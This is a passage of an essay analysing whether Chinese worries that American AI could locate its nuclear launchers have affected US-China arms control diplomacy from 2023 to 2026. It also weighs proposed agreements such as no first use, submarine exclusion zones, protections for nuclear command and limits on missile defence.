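China's interest in limits is easier to observe, though the record is ambiguous. China has called for human control over "relevant weapon systems" since 2021, and it accepted human control over nuclear use in the 2024 statement with Biden. But it did not endorse the declarations on military AI that many other countries supported at the 2023 and 2024 summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain. Saalman notes that China returned to the broader phrase "relevant weapon systems" in its 2025 white paper and did not single out nuclear weapons. By not endorsing the declarations, China passed up one easy way to reassure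 others, but reluctance to join a declaration shaped largely by Western governments does not prove that it wants dominance.

The regional-war reading fits the public evidence best. It explains the concentration on kill chains, drones and supplies, and why the PLA would start its search for American submarines in nearby waters. It also allows for a real fear that a war over Taiwan could put China's nuclear forces in danger. If Chinese undersea drones began waiting outside the American missile submarine bases in Washington state and Georgia, neither defending China's own submarines nor preparing for a war over Taiwan would adequately explain it.

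## Has the worry brought China closer to nuclear arms control?

So far it has not, at least in public. Between November 2023 and December 2026, China agreed with the United States that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. It also agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents and to discuss nuclear risks jointly with Washington and Moscow. But it accepted no limits on its forces, and published accounts of the talks give no sign that anyone discussed whether American AI could find China's missiles.

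### Reasons to bargain and reasons to hide

Fear for its second strike gives China a reason to negotiate. China can hide its launchers better and build more of them, but without an agreement it can't stop the United States from improving its sensors and missile defences. In his Brookings essay, Li describes an arrangement that would suit Beijing. Washington would accept that China can retaliate and give up damage limitation, and the two countries could then have a stable relationship despite their unequal arsenals. Li says one reason Washington has not agreed is that it worries a China safe from nuclear attack would use its conventional forces more aggressively.

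The same fear gives China reasons to keep its nuclear forces secret, but arms control usually requires each side to disclose what it has. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, required the two countries to exchange data on their missiles and bases and to admit each other's inspectors. For decades China protected its small force partly by hiding how many weapons it had, so even declaring a total would give up some protection.

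Suppose American sensors have located 130 Chinese mobile launchers. Without a declared total, a planner can't tell whether two more are hidden or twenty. If China has declared 132 and inspectors have confirmed that number, the planner knows that two are missing and will know when all of them have been found.

AI could make arms control disclosures more useful to an attacker. Inspectors' photographs would give software developers confirmed examples of real launchers, which are otherwise scarce, and a list of bases would show analysts where to start tracing vehicles. A treaty can restrict what inspectors record, but Chinese officers would have to rely on those restrictions for the survival of their force.

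Some secrets protect China much less than others. Anyone can count the new silos in commercial satellite images, so declaring their number would reveal little, but declaring which ones hold missiles would let an attacker ignore the rest. If AI eventually let the United States count China's mobile launchers, hiding the total would protect little too. Secrecy also works against China by encouraging Washington to assume the worst about the arsenal and spend more on finding it.

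China may also want to build more launchers before it negotiates. An attacker that can destroy 95% of China's launchers would leave one from a force of 20, but six or seven from a force of 132, so China would risk less by revealing the larger total. A treaty that capped launchers but not sensors would be particularly unattractive, because American software would keep improving, and a force that looked large enough when China signed might look too small ten years later. But Washington may respond to a larger Chinese force by building more itself, which would leave China no safer when talks began.

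Li gives other reasons for Chinese reluctance that have little to do with targeting. In the early 1990s China showed American nuclear scientists around its weapons laboratory and test site. The United States had indicated that it would invite Chinese scientists to its own test site in Nevada, but then refused to host them. Later in the decade, the Cox Report, the product of a congressional investigation, accused China of stealing warhead designs, and exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories stopped. In 2001 the Bush administration asked for strategic stability to be dropped from the agenda of a regular US-China conference. This is a Chinese expert's account, but it shows that China has sometimes been open about its nuclear work, although visits to a laboratory or test site reveal little about where launchers are hidden.

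### The talks of 2023 and their suspension

On 6 November 2023 Sun Xiaobo, the head of arms control at China's foreign ministry, met Mallory Stewart of the US State Department in Washington. It was the first such meeting in nearly five years and produced no specific result, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. The Chinese ministry's account, *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023), listed subjects such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, nuclear security and export controls. The Americans asked for more openness about China's nuclear forces and for practical steps to reduce risks, including in outer space, according to Marianas Variety's *US says China reveals little in arms control talks*. Neither government emphasised AI or the survival of China's missiles, though the American request for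 openness bore directly on that survival.

Nine days later, Presidents Biden and Xi met in San Francisco. The White House said their officials would continue consultations on arms control, but no second round of talks followed. According to a State Department spokesperson cited in *China declines to meet with US on nuclear arms control* (Hammer, 2024), by May 2024 China had declined another round and had given no substantive answer to American proposals for reducing the risk of conflict. In July China suspended the talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan.

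China's stated reason for suspending the nuclear talks was US arms sales to Taiwan, not AI or fear for its missiles. Taiwan may well have been a real reason, since Beijing objects to every such sale. But China had already been avoiding a second meeting for months, so it probably had little wish to continue the talks anyway.

### Who controls the weapons

In November 2024, four months after China suspended the talks, Biden and Xi issued a statement on AI and nuclear weapons. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the White House account, in which the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement did not address whether AI could threaten the survival of those weapons.

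Li, with good reason, sees no major obstacle to a consensus that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. Neither government wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and China can promise not to let one do so without revealing where its weapons are. The promise also requires no inspections, so neither side can check that the other keeps it.

Later statements used broader language:

| Date | Source of the wording | What humans should control |
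|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2025 | China's arms control white paper | "Relevant weapon systems" |
| September 2026 | Chinese account of the Trump-Xi summit | AI in general |
| November 2026 | US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Military decisions that use AI, especially major operations |

The white paper's phrase could cover more weapons than the 2024 statement, but it is vaguer because it does not specify which weapons are "relevant". China did not withdraw its earlier commitment.

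In an interview after the November 2026 summit, Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). A nuclear attack would be a major military operation, so this would cover the 2024 promise and more. In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention military operations or nuclear weapons.

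None of these formulas would prevent the attack that Chinese strategists fear. American software could find China's launchers, match weapons to them and recommend a strike. If the president then approved it, a human would have made the decision and the United States would have kept its commitment. At best, human control addresses another Chinese concern, that a machine might misread a crisis and start a war.

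### New START's expiry and the AI dialogue

New START expired in February 2026, ending the legal limit on how many strategic warheads the United States could deploy. The treaty did not cover China, AI or the survival of Chinese missiles, but its end could make China more vulnerable even if American sensors did not improve. An attack on China's new silos with two warheads each would now take more than a third of the deployed American force. If the United States deployed another 1,000 warheads from storage, the same attack would take less than a quarter of the larger force.

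President Trump wanted "a new, improved and modernized" treaty that included China, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*. China has less reason to accept limits, because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Beijing used this argument to reject three-way reductions long before its experts worried about AI. On the sidelines of international meetings in 2026, Chinese and American officials did quietly discuss one nuclear matter, an American allegation that China had resumed testing.

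AI was on the agenda when Xi visited the White House in September, but nuclear arms control does not appear among the results. People's Daily Online's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists establishing an AI dialogue, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. These were still plans, and Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

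The first item on China's list was a promise to build a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Li's essay describes two Chinese schools of thought on what "strategic stability" means. One, to which he belongs, uses the term in the nuclear sense, as Ding and Jiang do. The other, which has more influence among foreign policy practitioners, uses it to mean stability in the whole relationship between two countries, of which nuclear weapons are only one part. The Chinese accounts of the 2026 summits fit the broader meaning much better, because they place the phrase alongside trade, drug enforcement and Taiwan. In that sense, Trump could endorse it without accepting mutual vulnerability or giving up any missile interceptors.

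The AI channel could still reduce one nuclear danger. If an AI program accidentally broke into a Chinese military network, a quick message might stop Beijing from treating the intrusion as the start of an attack. But the channel would do nothing about American surveillance of launchers, which is deliberate and secret, because Washington would have no reason to report it as an incident. Lonergan calls the dialogue and the channel confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstanding, and says they are not arms control because they don't restrain either country's AI or include any means of verification.

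The choice of who runs the AI talks may also limit what the talks cover. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the two countries' trade negotiations, discussed the proposal before the summit. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways to test advanced models before release and to keep human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Those subjects are useful, but officials who test commercial models are unlikely to know how well American satellites can track a launcher.

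### The Shenzhen summit

On 19 November 2026 Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen, the first meeting between the leaders of all three countries. Trump had said his goal was denuclearisation. The leaders issued a short declaration, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Three of its four points concern reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and the International Criminal Court. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons".

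The declaration sets no limits on weapons and no timetable for the dialogue, and it does not mention AI, missile defence or the survival of nuclear forces. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed its sentence about nuclear war in 1985, and China and the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty repeated it in January 2022.

The promised dialogue is new and matters more than the rest of what the declaration says about nuclear weapons. It brings China into official nuclear discussions with both larger nuclear powers, three years after its last arms control meeting with the United States. But China can talk about risks without discussing reductions, which it has consistently refused to negotiate with Washington and Moscow. Putin acknowledged afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according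 to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

AI also came up that day, separately from the nuclear text. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) reports that Putin offered to cooperate on governing AI and that Xi called for ways to communicate in a crisis and prevent misjudgement. These could help during a false alarm, but in that account Xi did not connect nuclear risk to AI. Trump said that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he also rejected global regulation of the technology.

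Xi's silence on China's usual condition for arms control attracted more attention. China has traditionally said it will not engage in arms control with the United States or Russia until they make deep cuts to their arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) pointed out that Xi repeated China's call for the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons but not this condition. He may have been signalling flexibility, or he may simply have thought it impolite for a host to demand cuts from two guests. One omission from a summit speech is weak evidence that the policy has changed.

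Trump's account suggests that the demand has survived in some form. He told Fox News that morning that he would love China to stop building nuclear weapons. He said the Chinese had answered that they would stop, "but will you reduce your nuclear weapons by 2,000 weapons?" Trump said this was hard for him to do. Neither the declaration nor Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions such an exchange, and Trump did not say who had made the offer or whether the American cuts would have to come first.

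If the figure is right, the cut would be large but would do little about the vulnerability that Chinese writers on AI describe. Removing 2,000 of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the American military stockpile would leave about 1,700, more than twice as many as China has. About 1,700 of the 3,700 are strategic warheads on missiles or at bomber bases, so Washington could in principle make the whole cut without removing any of those. The cut would help protect China's silos by limiting how many extra warheads the United States could deploy later, but it would not affect American satellites, sonar or targeting software.

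### Which way the record points

China's choices since 2023 fit the reasons for secrecy better than the reasons for bargaining. It has accepted measures that reveal nothing about its forces, such as human control, an AI warning channel and talks about risk, but not the openness that Washington asked for in 2023, and it has kept expanding its arsenal. If fear of AI-enabled sensing were pushing Beijing towards a deal, Chinese officials would probably have asked for limits on that sensing. They have objected loudly to American missile defence, but in these meetings they do not seem to have publicly demanded anything comparable on AI.

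China warned in a 2021 position paper, which Lonergan quotes, that military AI could damage "global strategic balance and stability", so it had the argument available before the nuclear talks of 2023. The omission may mean that China's leaders are not concerned, or that they think complaining about a particular American capability would reveal which of their forces they consider weakest. Negotiators may also have raised the subject in private, since the official accounts of these meetings are short and could have left it out.

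It is harder to show that the worry about AI caused any of this. China's objection to being treated like two much larger nuclear powers, its anger over Taiwan and its long-standing secrecy would probably have produced much the same record without that worry. Fear of AI gives Beijing another reason to keep positions it already had.

Washington has also given China little reason to expect a bargain over AI. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, his administration tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Even if Xi had asked for limits on AI-enabled sensing, Trump would probably have refused.

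Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Florida. The first agenda for the nuclear dialogue should be more informative than the declaration, particularly if China asks to discuss the tracking of its missiles or returns to its demand for cuts first.

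## Which agreements would address the worry itself?

To address the fear itself, an agreement would have to make China's weapons harder to find or destroy, or make Washington less likely to try. Many of the proposals now under discussion would do neither. They aim to stop an accident or a misunderstanding from starting a war. A promise that only humans will decide to use nuclear weapons would also not make China's missiles harder to find.

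Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, sees little prospect of immediate arms control agreements. He instead proposes targeted measures on transparency, signalling and restraint, and wants each government to examine how its own policies look to the other. The table compares the main proposals, including some much more ambitious than his.

| Proposal | Effect on China's ability to retaliate | What Washington would give up | Could China check it? |
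|---|---|---|---|
| US acknowledgement of mutual vulnerability | Indirect, through later US decisions | The stated aim of limiting damage from China | It could watch what the US builds |
| Mutual no first use | Rules out a nuclear first strike, but not a conventional one | The threat of nuclear first use to defend allies | No |
| Restraint in tracking submarines | Protects submarines in agreed waters | Tracking that would also help in a conventional war | Barely |
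| No attacks on nuclear command | Helps the order to retaliate get through | One way of delaying or preventing retaliation | Only once an attack had begun |
| Limits on missile defence | Lets more surviving warheads through | Some protection from every nuclear-armed rival | Interceptors, yes; software, no |
| Hotline for AI incidents | None | Very little | It could not be sure a message was true |
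| Exchanges on AI in nuclear systems | None, unless they cover tracking | Some secrecy | In part |

### Accepting that China can retaliate

White's *To Reassure U.S. Allies in Asia, Admit Mutual Vulnerability With China* (2018) pointed out that no American strategy document had acknowledged mutual vulnerability with China. Defense One's *How Cyber Ops Increase the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* (2021) contrasted this with American policy towards Russia and equated mutual vulnerability with Reagan and Gorbachev's statement that a nuclear war cannot be won. The United States and China have since endorsed that statement together, in 2022 and again in Shenzhen, but the United States has not given up damage limitation. An acknowledgement would have to be more specific to reassure China. For example, the United States could say that it will not try to build forces able to prevent Chinese retaliation.

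George Perkovich of the Carnegie Endowment argues for a declaration of mutual vulnerability. He defines the term more broadly than usual, to include the danger that a conventional war could turn nuclear, and discusses steps the two countries could take after the declaration to make the policy believable.

Those later steps would matter more than the declaration, which would not make any launcher harder to find. The declaration would mainly be useful in American budget debates. If the Pentagon wanted enough satellites to follow every Chinese launcher, members of Congress could ask how that fitted the policy. China could also monitor American purchases, even though it could not verify what American leaders believed. It would know that a new president could withdraw the declaration in a day and that the satellites and interceptors would remain.

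An American offer might also come too late. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Chinese officials increasingly say that the two countries should stabilise their political relationship before discussing nuclear issues. Zhao (2022), in *Why the United States Should Discuss Mutual Nuclear Vulnerability with China*, warned that competition would become much harder to contain if China felt it needed nuclear forces to manage escalation in a war as well as for basic retaliation. Acknowledging mutual vulnerability would do less to satisfy a government with that larger aim.

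### Promising not to strike first

In a July 2024 working paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs encouraged the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to conclude a treaty on mutual no first use, or at least to issue a political statement.

If Washington kept such a promise, China's mobile launchers would be harder to destroy. A conventional warhead that had to land within 50 metres of a launcher to destroy it would cover less than a three-thousandth of the area covered by the nuclear warhead in Li's model, so American sensors would have to locate each launcher far more precisely. But the promise would allow conventional strikes, cyberattacks and tracking, all of which Chinese writers on AI fear.

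China would also have no way to verify the promise, because American missiles that are ready to fire would look the same before and after the treaty. Many Americans have the same doubt about China's existing pledge.

The Biden administration rejected China's proposal for a no-first-use treaty. A State Department official quoted by The Washington Times (2024) called it a likely attempt to "deflect responsibility" for China's refusal to hold substantive talks. Bonnie Jenkins, then the top American arms control official, told senators that China's growing arsenal undermined the offer, according to Morning Star's *US dismisses Chinese proposal for no-first-use treaty between nuclear-armed states*. Alberque's *China and No First Use* also argues that the proposal is less reasonable than it sounds.

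Another obstacle is that some American allies opposed no first use when Presidents Obama and Biden showed interest in it. According to APLN's *It's Time to Talk About No First Use*, Japan worries that an unconditional American promise might embolden China to use its conventional forces. A writer in Asia Times nevertheless thinks China's offer may be the most concrete proposal available for reducing nuclear danger, though it is much less specific about how anyone would know the promises were sincere than about what governments would promise.

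In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association suggests that the nuclear powers move away from plans for prompt retaliation and agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. These steps would reduce the danger from false alarms, but if China feared for its silos, it might see launch on warning as its best protection. It would probably want some American restraint first.

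### Leaving submarines alone

Damage limitation against China includes following its missile submarines. ACDIS (2020), a University of Illinois arms control programme, listed that aim among the reasons for moving American attack submarines to bases in Guam, Hawaii and California.

During the Cold War, strategists, peace researchers and some military planners worried about American and Soviet submarines pursuing each other. The Simons Foundation's *Nuclear Submarines in the Arctic* (2018) describes their proposals for zones where anti-submarine warfare would be banned. A modern version might keep American attack submarines and underwater drones out of the Bohai Sea, where a Chinese submarine could hide and still reach part of the United States with its missiles. In return, China could keep its drones away from American missile submarine bases.

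Washington would give up fairly little by accepting an exclusion zone in the Bohai Sea, because those waters are shallow, enclosed and well defended. A zone in the South China Sea would protect the submarines based on Hainan, but it would be a much larger concession because it would keep American forces out of waters that they would want to use in a war over Taiwan and that several of China's neighbours claim. Neither side could easily verify compliance, since attack submarines try to stay silent whether or not they are respecting the zone. China would need better submarine detection to police the agreement, and that could alarm Washington.

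In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) think governments are unlikely to ban useful military AI outright. They suggest rules for provocative behaviour instead, modelled on the US–Soviet agreements of 1972 on incidents at sea and 1989 on dangerous military activities. Their examples of such behaviour include a 2023 plan by Australia, Britain and the United States to test AI that searches sonar data for Chinese submarines. Such rules might require a drone to keep its distance from a submarine. They would prevent collisions and some frightening encounters, but a drone could obey them and still report the submarine's position.

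The need for restraint depends partly on how the technology develops. Stefanick (2025) expects new undersea sensors and drones to be better at protecting missile submarines than at threatening them over long periods. If that is right, Washington would lose little by agreeing not to follow China's. But the submarines China has at sea now are older and noisier, and Zhao warned in 2018 that growing pressure on them could lead China to reconsider its unconditional promise of no first use. That could give its adversaries more reason to hunt the submarines.

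### Leaving nuclear command alone

In 2014 Richard Danzig of the Center for a New American Security proposed that the United States, China and Russia promise not to attack one another's nuclear command systems, according to Nextgov's *Are Cyber Arms Control Agreements Imminent or Impossible?* (2018). This would directly address the Chinese fear that crews might survive a first strike but never receive an order to fire. The United States would lose one way of limiting damage in a nuclear war, but its own command systems would be safer if China kept the promise.

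The two proposals published in September 2026 are weaker, because both would still let an American officer order a cyberattack on China's nuclear command. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command on its own, AsiaOne reports, and would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy.

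Jiang and a co-author wrote the fullest Chinese account of how American AI could expose China's missiles. Yet none of his proposals that AsiaOne describes would limit the search for launchers or submarines. He may have thought Washington would refuse such limits, or he may have kept to subjects on which the two sides could agree.

Spying makes even Danzig's stronger promise hard to verify. An intruder who can read messages on a network may also be able to block them, so Chinese engineers who found American code would not know whether it was there for spying or attack. According to the South China Morning Post, *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021) found that the two countries lacked an effective way to manage this problem and did not fully understand the danger.

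Physical attacks would need rules too. In May 2025 India struck a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues recount that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said his country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. But a ban on striking such places would hamper the United States in a war over Taiwan, because some Chinese radars and communications may serve both nuclear and conventional forces. Washington would also fear that China might move ordinary headquarters into protected sites.

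### Limits on interceptors, satellites and software

An agreement limited to offensive weapons would leave out much of what China fears, including missile defence and threats to command systems. The Carnegie Endowment's *Reimagining Nuclear Arms Control* (2021) makes this point and offers nine proposals to fill such gaps, three of them for treaties.

A limit on missile defence would make Chinese missiles that survived a first strike more likely to reach their targets, however the attacker had found the others. Inspectors could count interceptors on land, and satellites could photograph large radars. Interceptors on ships or in orbit would be harder to count, and the United States is unlikely to offer a limit because of Golden Dome.

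Better software could also weaken a limit on interceptors that both sides obeyed. Suppose a treaty allows 40 interceptors, and the defender has to fire four at each warhead because it cannot reliably tell warheads from decoys. Its 40 interceptors are then enough to intercept ten warheads. If AI improved detection of decoys so that two interceptors per warhead were enough, the same 40 could intercept 20. If 20 Chinese warheads survived a first strike, the number getting through could fall from ten to none without the United States building more interceptors.

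A cap on radar satellites would more directly address China's fears about its mobile launchers. If the cap left 13 minutes between satellite passes, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel almost nine kilometres unobserved. China could check compliance by counting the satellites from the ground. But commercial and allied satellites could fill some of the gaps, and the United States would also lose coverage of tanks, ships and air defences.

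Software would be much harder to limit. To verify that the United States had no program for recognising Chinese launchers, inspectors would have to examine American code, training data and every computer that might hold a copy of such a program. Washington would be very unlikely to agree to this, because inspectors who found a program could learn which features of a launcher it relied on, and China could then disguise those features. Even if the inspectors found nothing, American engineers could train a program after they left, using images collected for another purpose.

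### Hotlines and exchanges

The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September is among the measures that require the smallest concessions, since it would not change the balance of AI power, as Lonergan notes. The American account of the summit describes it as a channel for "SI incidents", short for super intelligence, so it is unclear whether it would cover an ordinary military cyber operation.

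Jiang proposes a dedicated military hotline. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. The first country could use the hotline to explain what had happened before the other retaliated.

The hotline would work only if officials answered it. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She argues that junior officers have little freedom to respond and that China's leaders may need days to decide what to say. An AI incident involving nuclear command could leave them only minutes. They would also have to decide whether to believe the caller, since a government that had launched a deliberate attack would have reason to call it an accident.

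Talks about AI in nuclear systems could go further, depending on the agenda. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) proposed that the two leaders share their views on how AI might cause nuclear escalation. Su and colleagues propose that nuclear powers identify which features of AI systems they consider destabilising. If China named the tracking of mobile launchers, the talks would finally address its fear of losing its second strike. Kimball makes the more technical suggestion that experts discuss automatic "firebreaks" to stop AI-enabled actions from leading to nuclear escalation.

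Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, is more hopeful about this subject than about traditional arms control. In November it announced a project to find measures that Beijing and different American governments might accept. It acknowledges that AI changes quickly, that militaries want to keep their options open and that private companies are involved. But it argues that militaries take years to absorb new technology, which would give an agreement time to work, and that commercial testing standards are already partly public.

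The argument about time fits nuclear command, where armed forces adopt new systems slowly, better than it fits the search for launchers. Satellites take years to build, but once they are in orbit, their owner could much more quickly improve the software that searches their data. Public testing standards could help show that a warning system rarely raises false alarms, but they would be of little use for a classified tracking program, whose existence Washington might not admit.

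### The American case against restraint

Many American strategists do not see damage limitation as a threat that Washington should bargain away. In the earlier calculation, better sensors cut the number of Chinese warheads that land from ten to two, which could save millions of American lives.

Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, makes a full case against mutual vulnerability for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. He argues that China or Russia might fire a handful of missiles at the United States or an ally, expecting Washington to hold back for fear of more. Against strong defences, the attacker would need dozens or hundreds of missiles and could expect an overwhelming reply, so it might not attack at all. Defences would also give allies more reason to trust American protection, because Washington would have less to fear from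 defending them. Acton and Panda (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power*, expect the credibility of America's commitments to its allies to erode whatever Washington does, so any step that might speed this up would meet resistance.

Peters also thinks that mutual vulnerability fails with three large nuclear powers, because two could together disarm the third. He finds no case in which an adversary reciprocated unilateral American restraint. To support this, he quotes Harold Brown, a defence secretary in the 1970s, on the Soviet Union: "When we build, they build, when we stop, they build."

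The needs of conventional war also make it harder for the United States to promise not to track China's nuclear launchers. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so American forces defending Guam would have to search for launchers that also belong to China's nuclear force. A promise that exempted the DF-26 would leave part of China's fear in place, while one that covered it would also shield conventional missiles from tracking. The same problem arises at sea, where sonar that can find an attack submarine can usually find a missile submarine too.

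### What restraint could buy

Peters's evidence about reciprocity counts mainly against unilateral restraint by Washington. He makes an exception for formal agreements, which most of the proposals here would require. His argument about three powers also applies to China. He wants the United States to be able to retaliate even if two rivals attack together, and China has a much smaller arsenal with which to ensure it could retaliate against one. Peters concedes that a country that can both survive a first strike and disarm a rival may look highly threatening to that rival, and that weapons alone may not produce stability.

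Restraint could also leave fewer missiles pointed at the United States. Suppose China wants 20 launchers to survive an attack. If 10% would survive, it needs 200 launchers, but if better American sensors cut the share to 2%, it needs 1,000. A president would have to be very confident in those sensors to prefer facing 1,000 launchers, because the extra 800 could also fire at American cities if the sensors failed. If China were confident it could retaliate after an attack, it would also have less reason to launch on warning, and so would be less likely to start a nuclear war because of a false alarm.

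But Chinese leaders may also want more missiles for status, or to keep Washington out of a war over Taiwan, and a secure second strike would not remove those reasons. Launch on warning is more closely tied to fear of a disarming attack, so reassurance may do the most good there.

Damage limitation may also be a poor way to reassure allies if it no longer works. White argued that admitting mutual vulnerability would reassure them more. An ally who doubts that Washington could escape Chinese retaliation has little reason to rely on a strategy that assumes it can. Reif (2026) adds in *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* that the United States should pursue arms control now, because a build-up would give it no bargaining leverage in the near term.

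Any bargain would have to reconcile American restraint with American demands for openness. In April 2026 a US official said that Washington had given China and Russia detailed proposals on transparency, risk reduction and nuclear testing, but diplomats could not confirm that a written proposal existed, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). China could declare the number of its silos, which satellites have already photographed, in exchange for a limit on interceptors at known American sites. Both sides could verify compliance, but the deal would not cover the satellites that search for China's mobile launchers.
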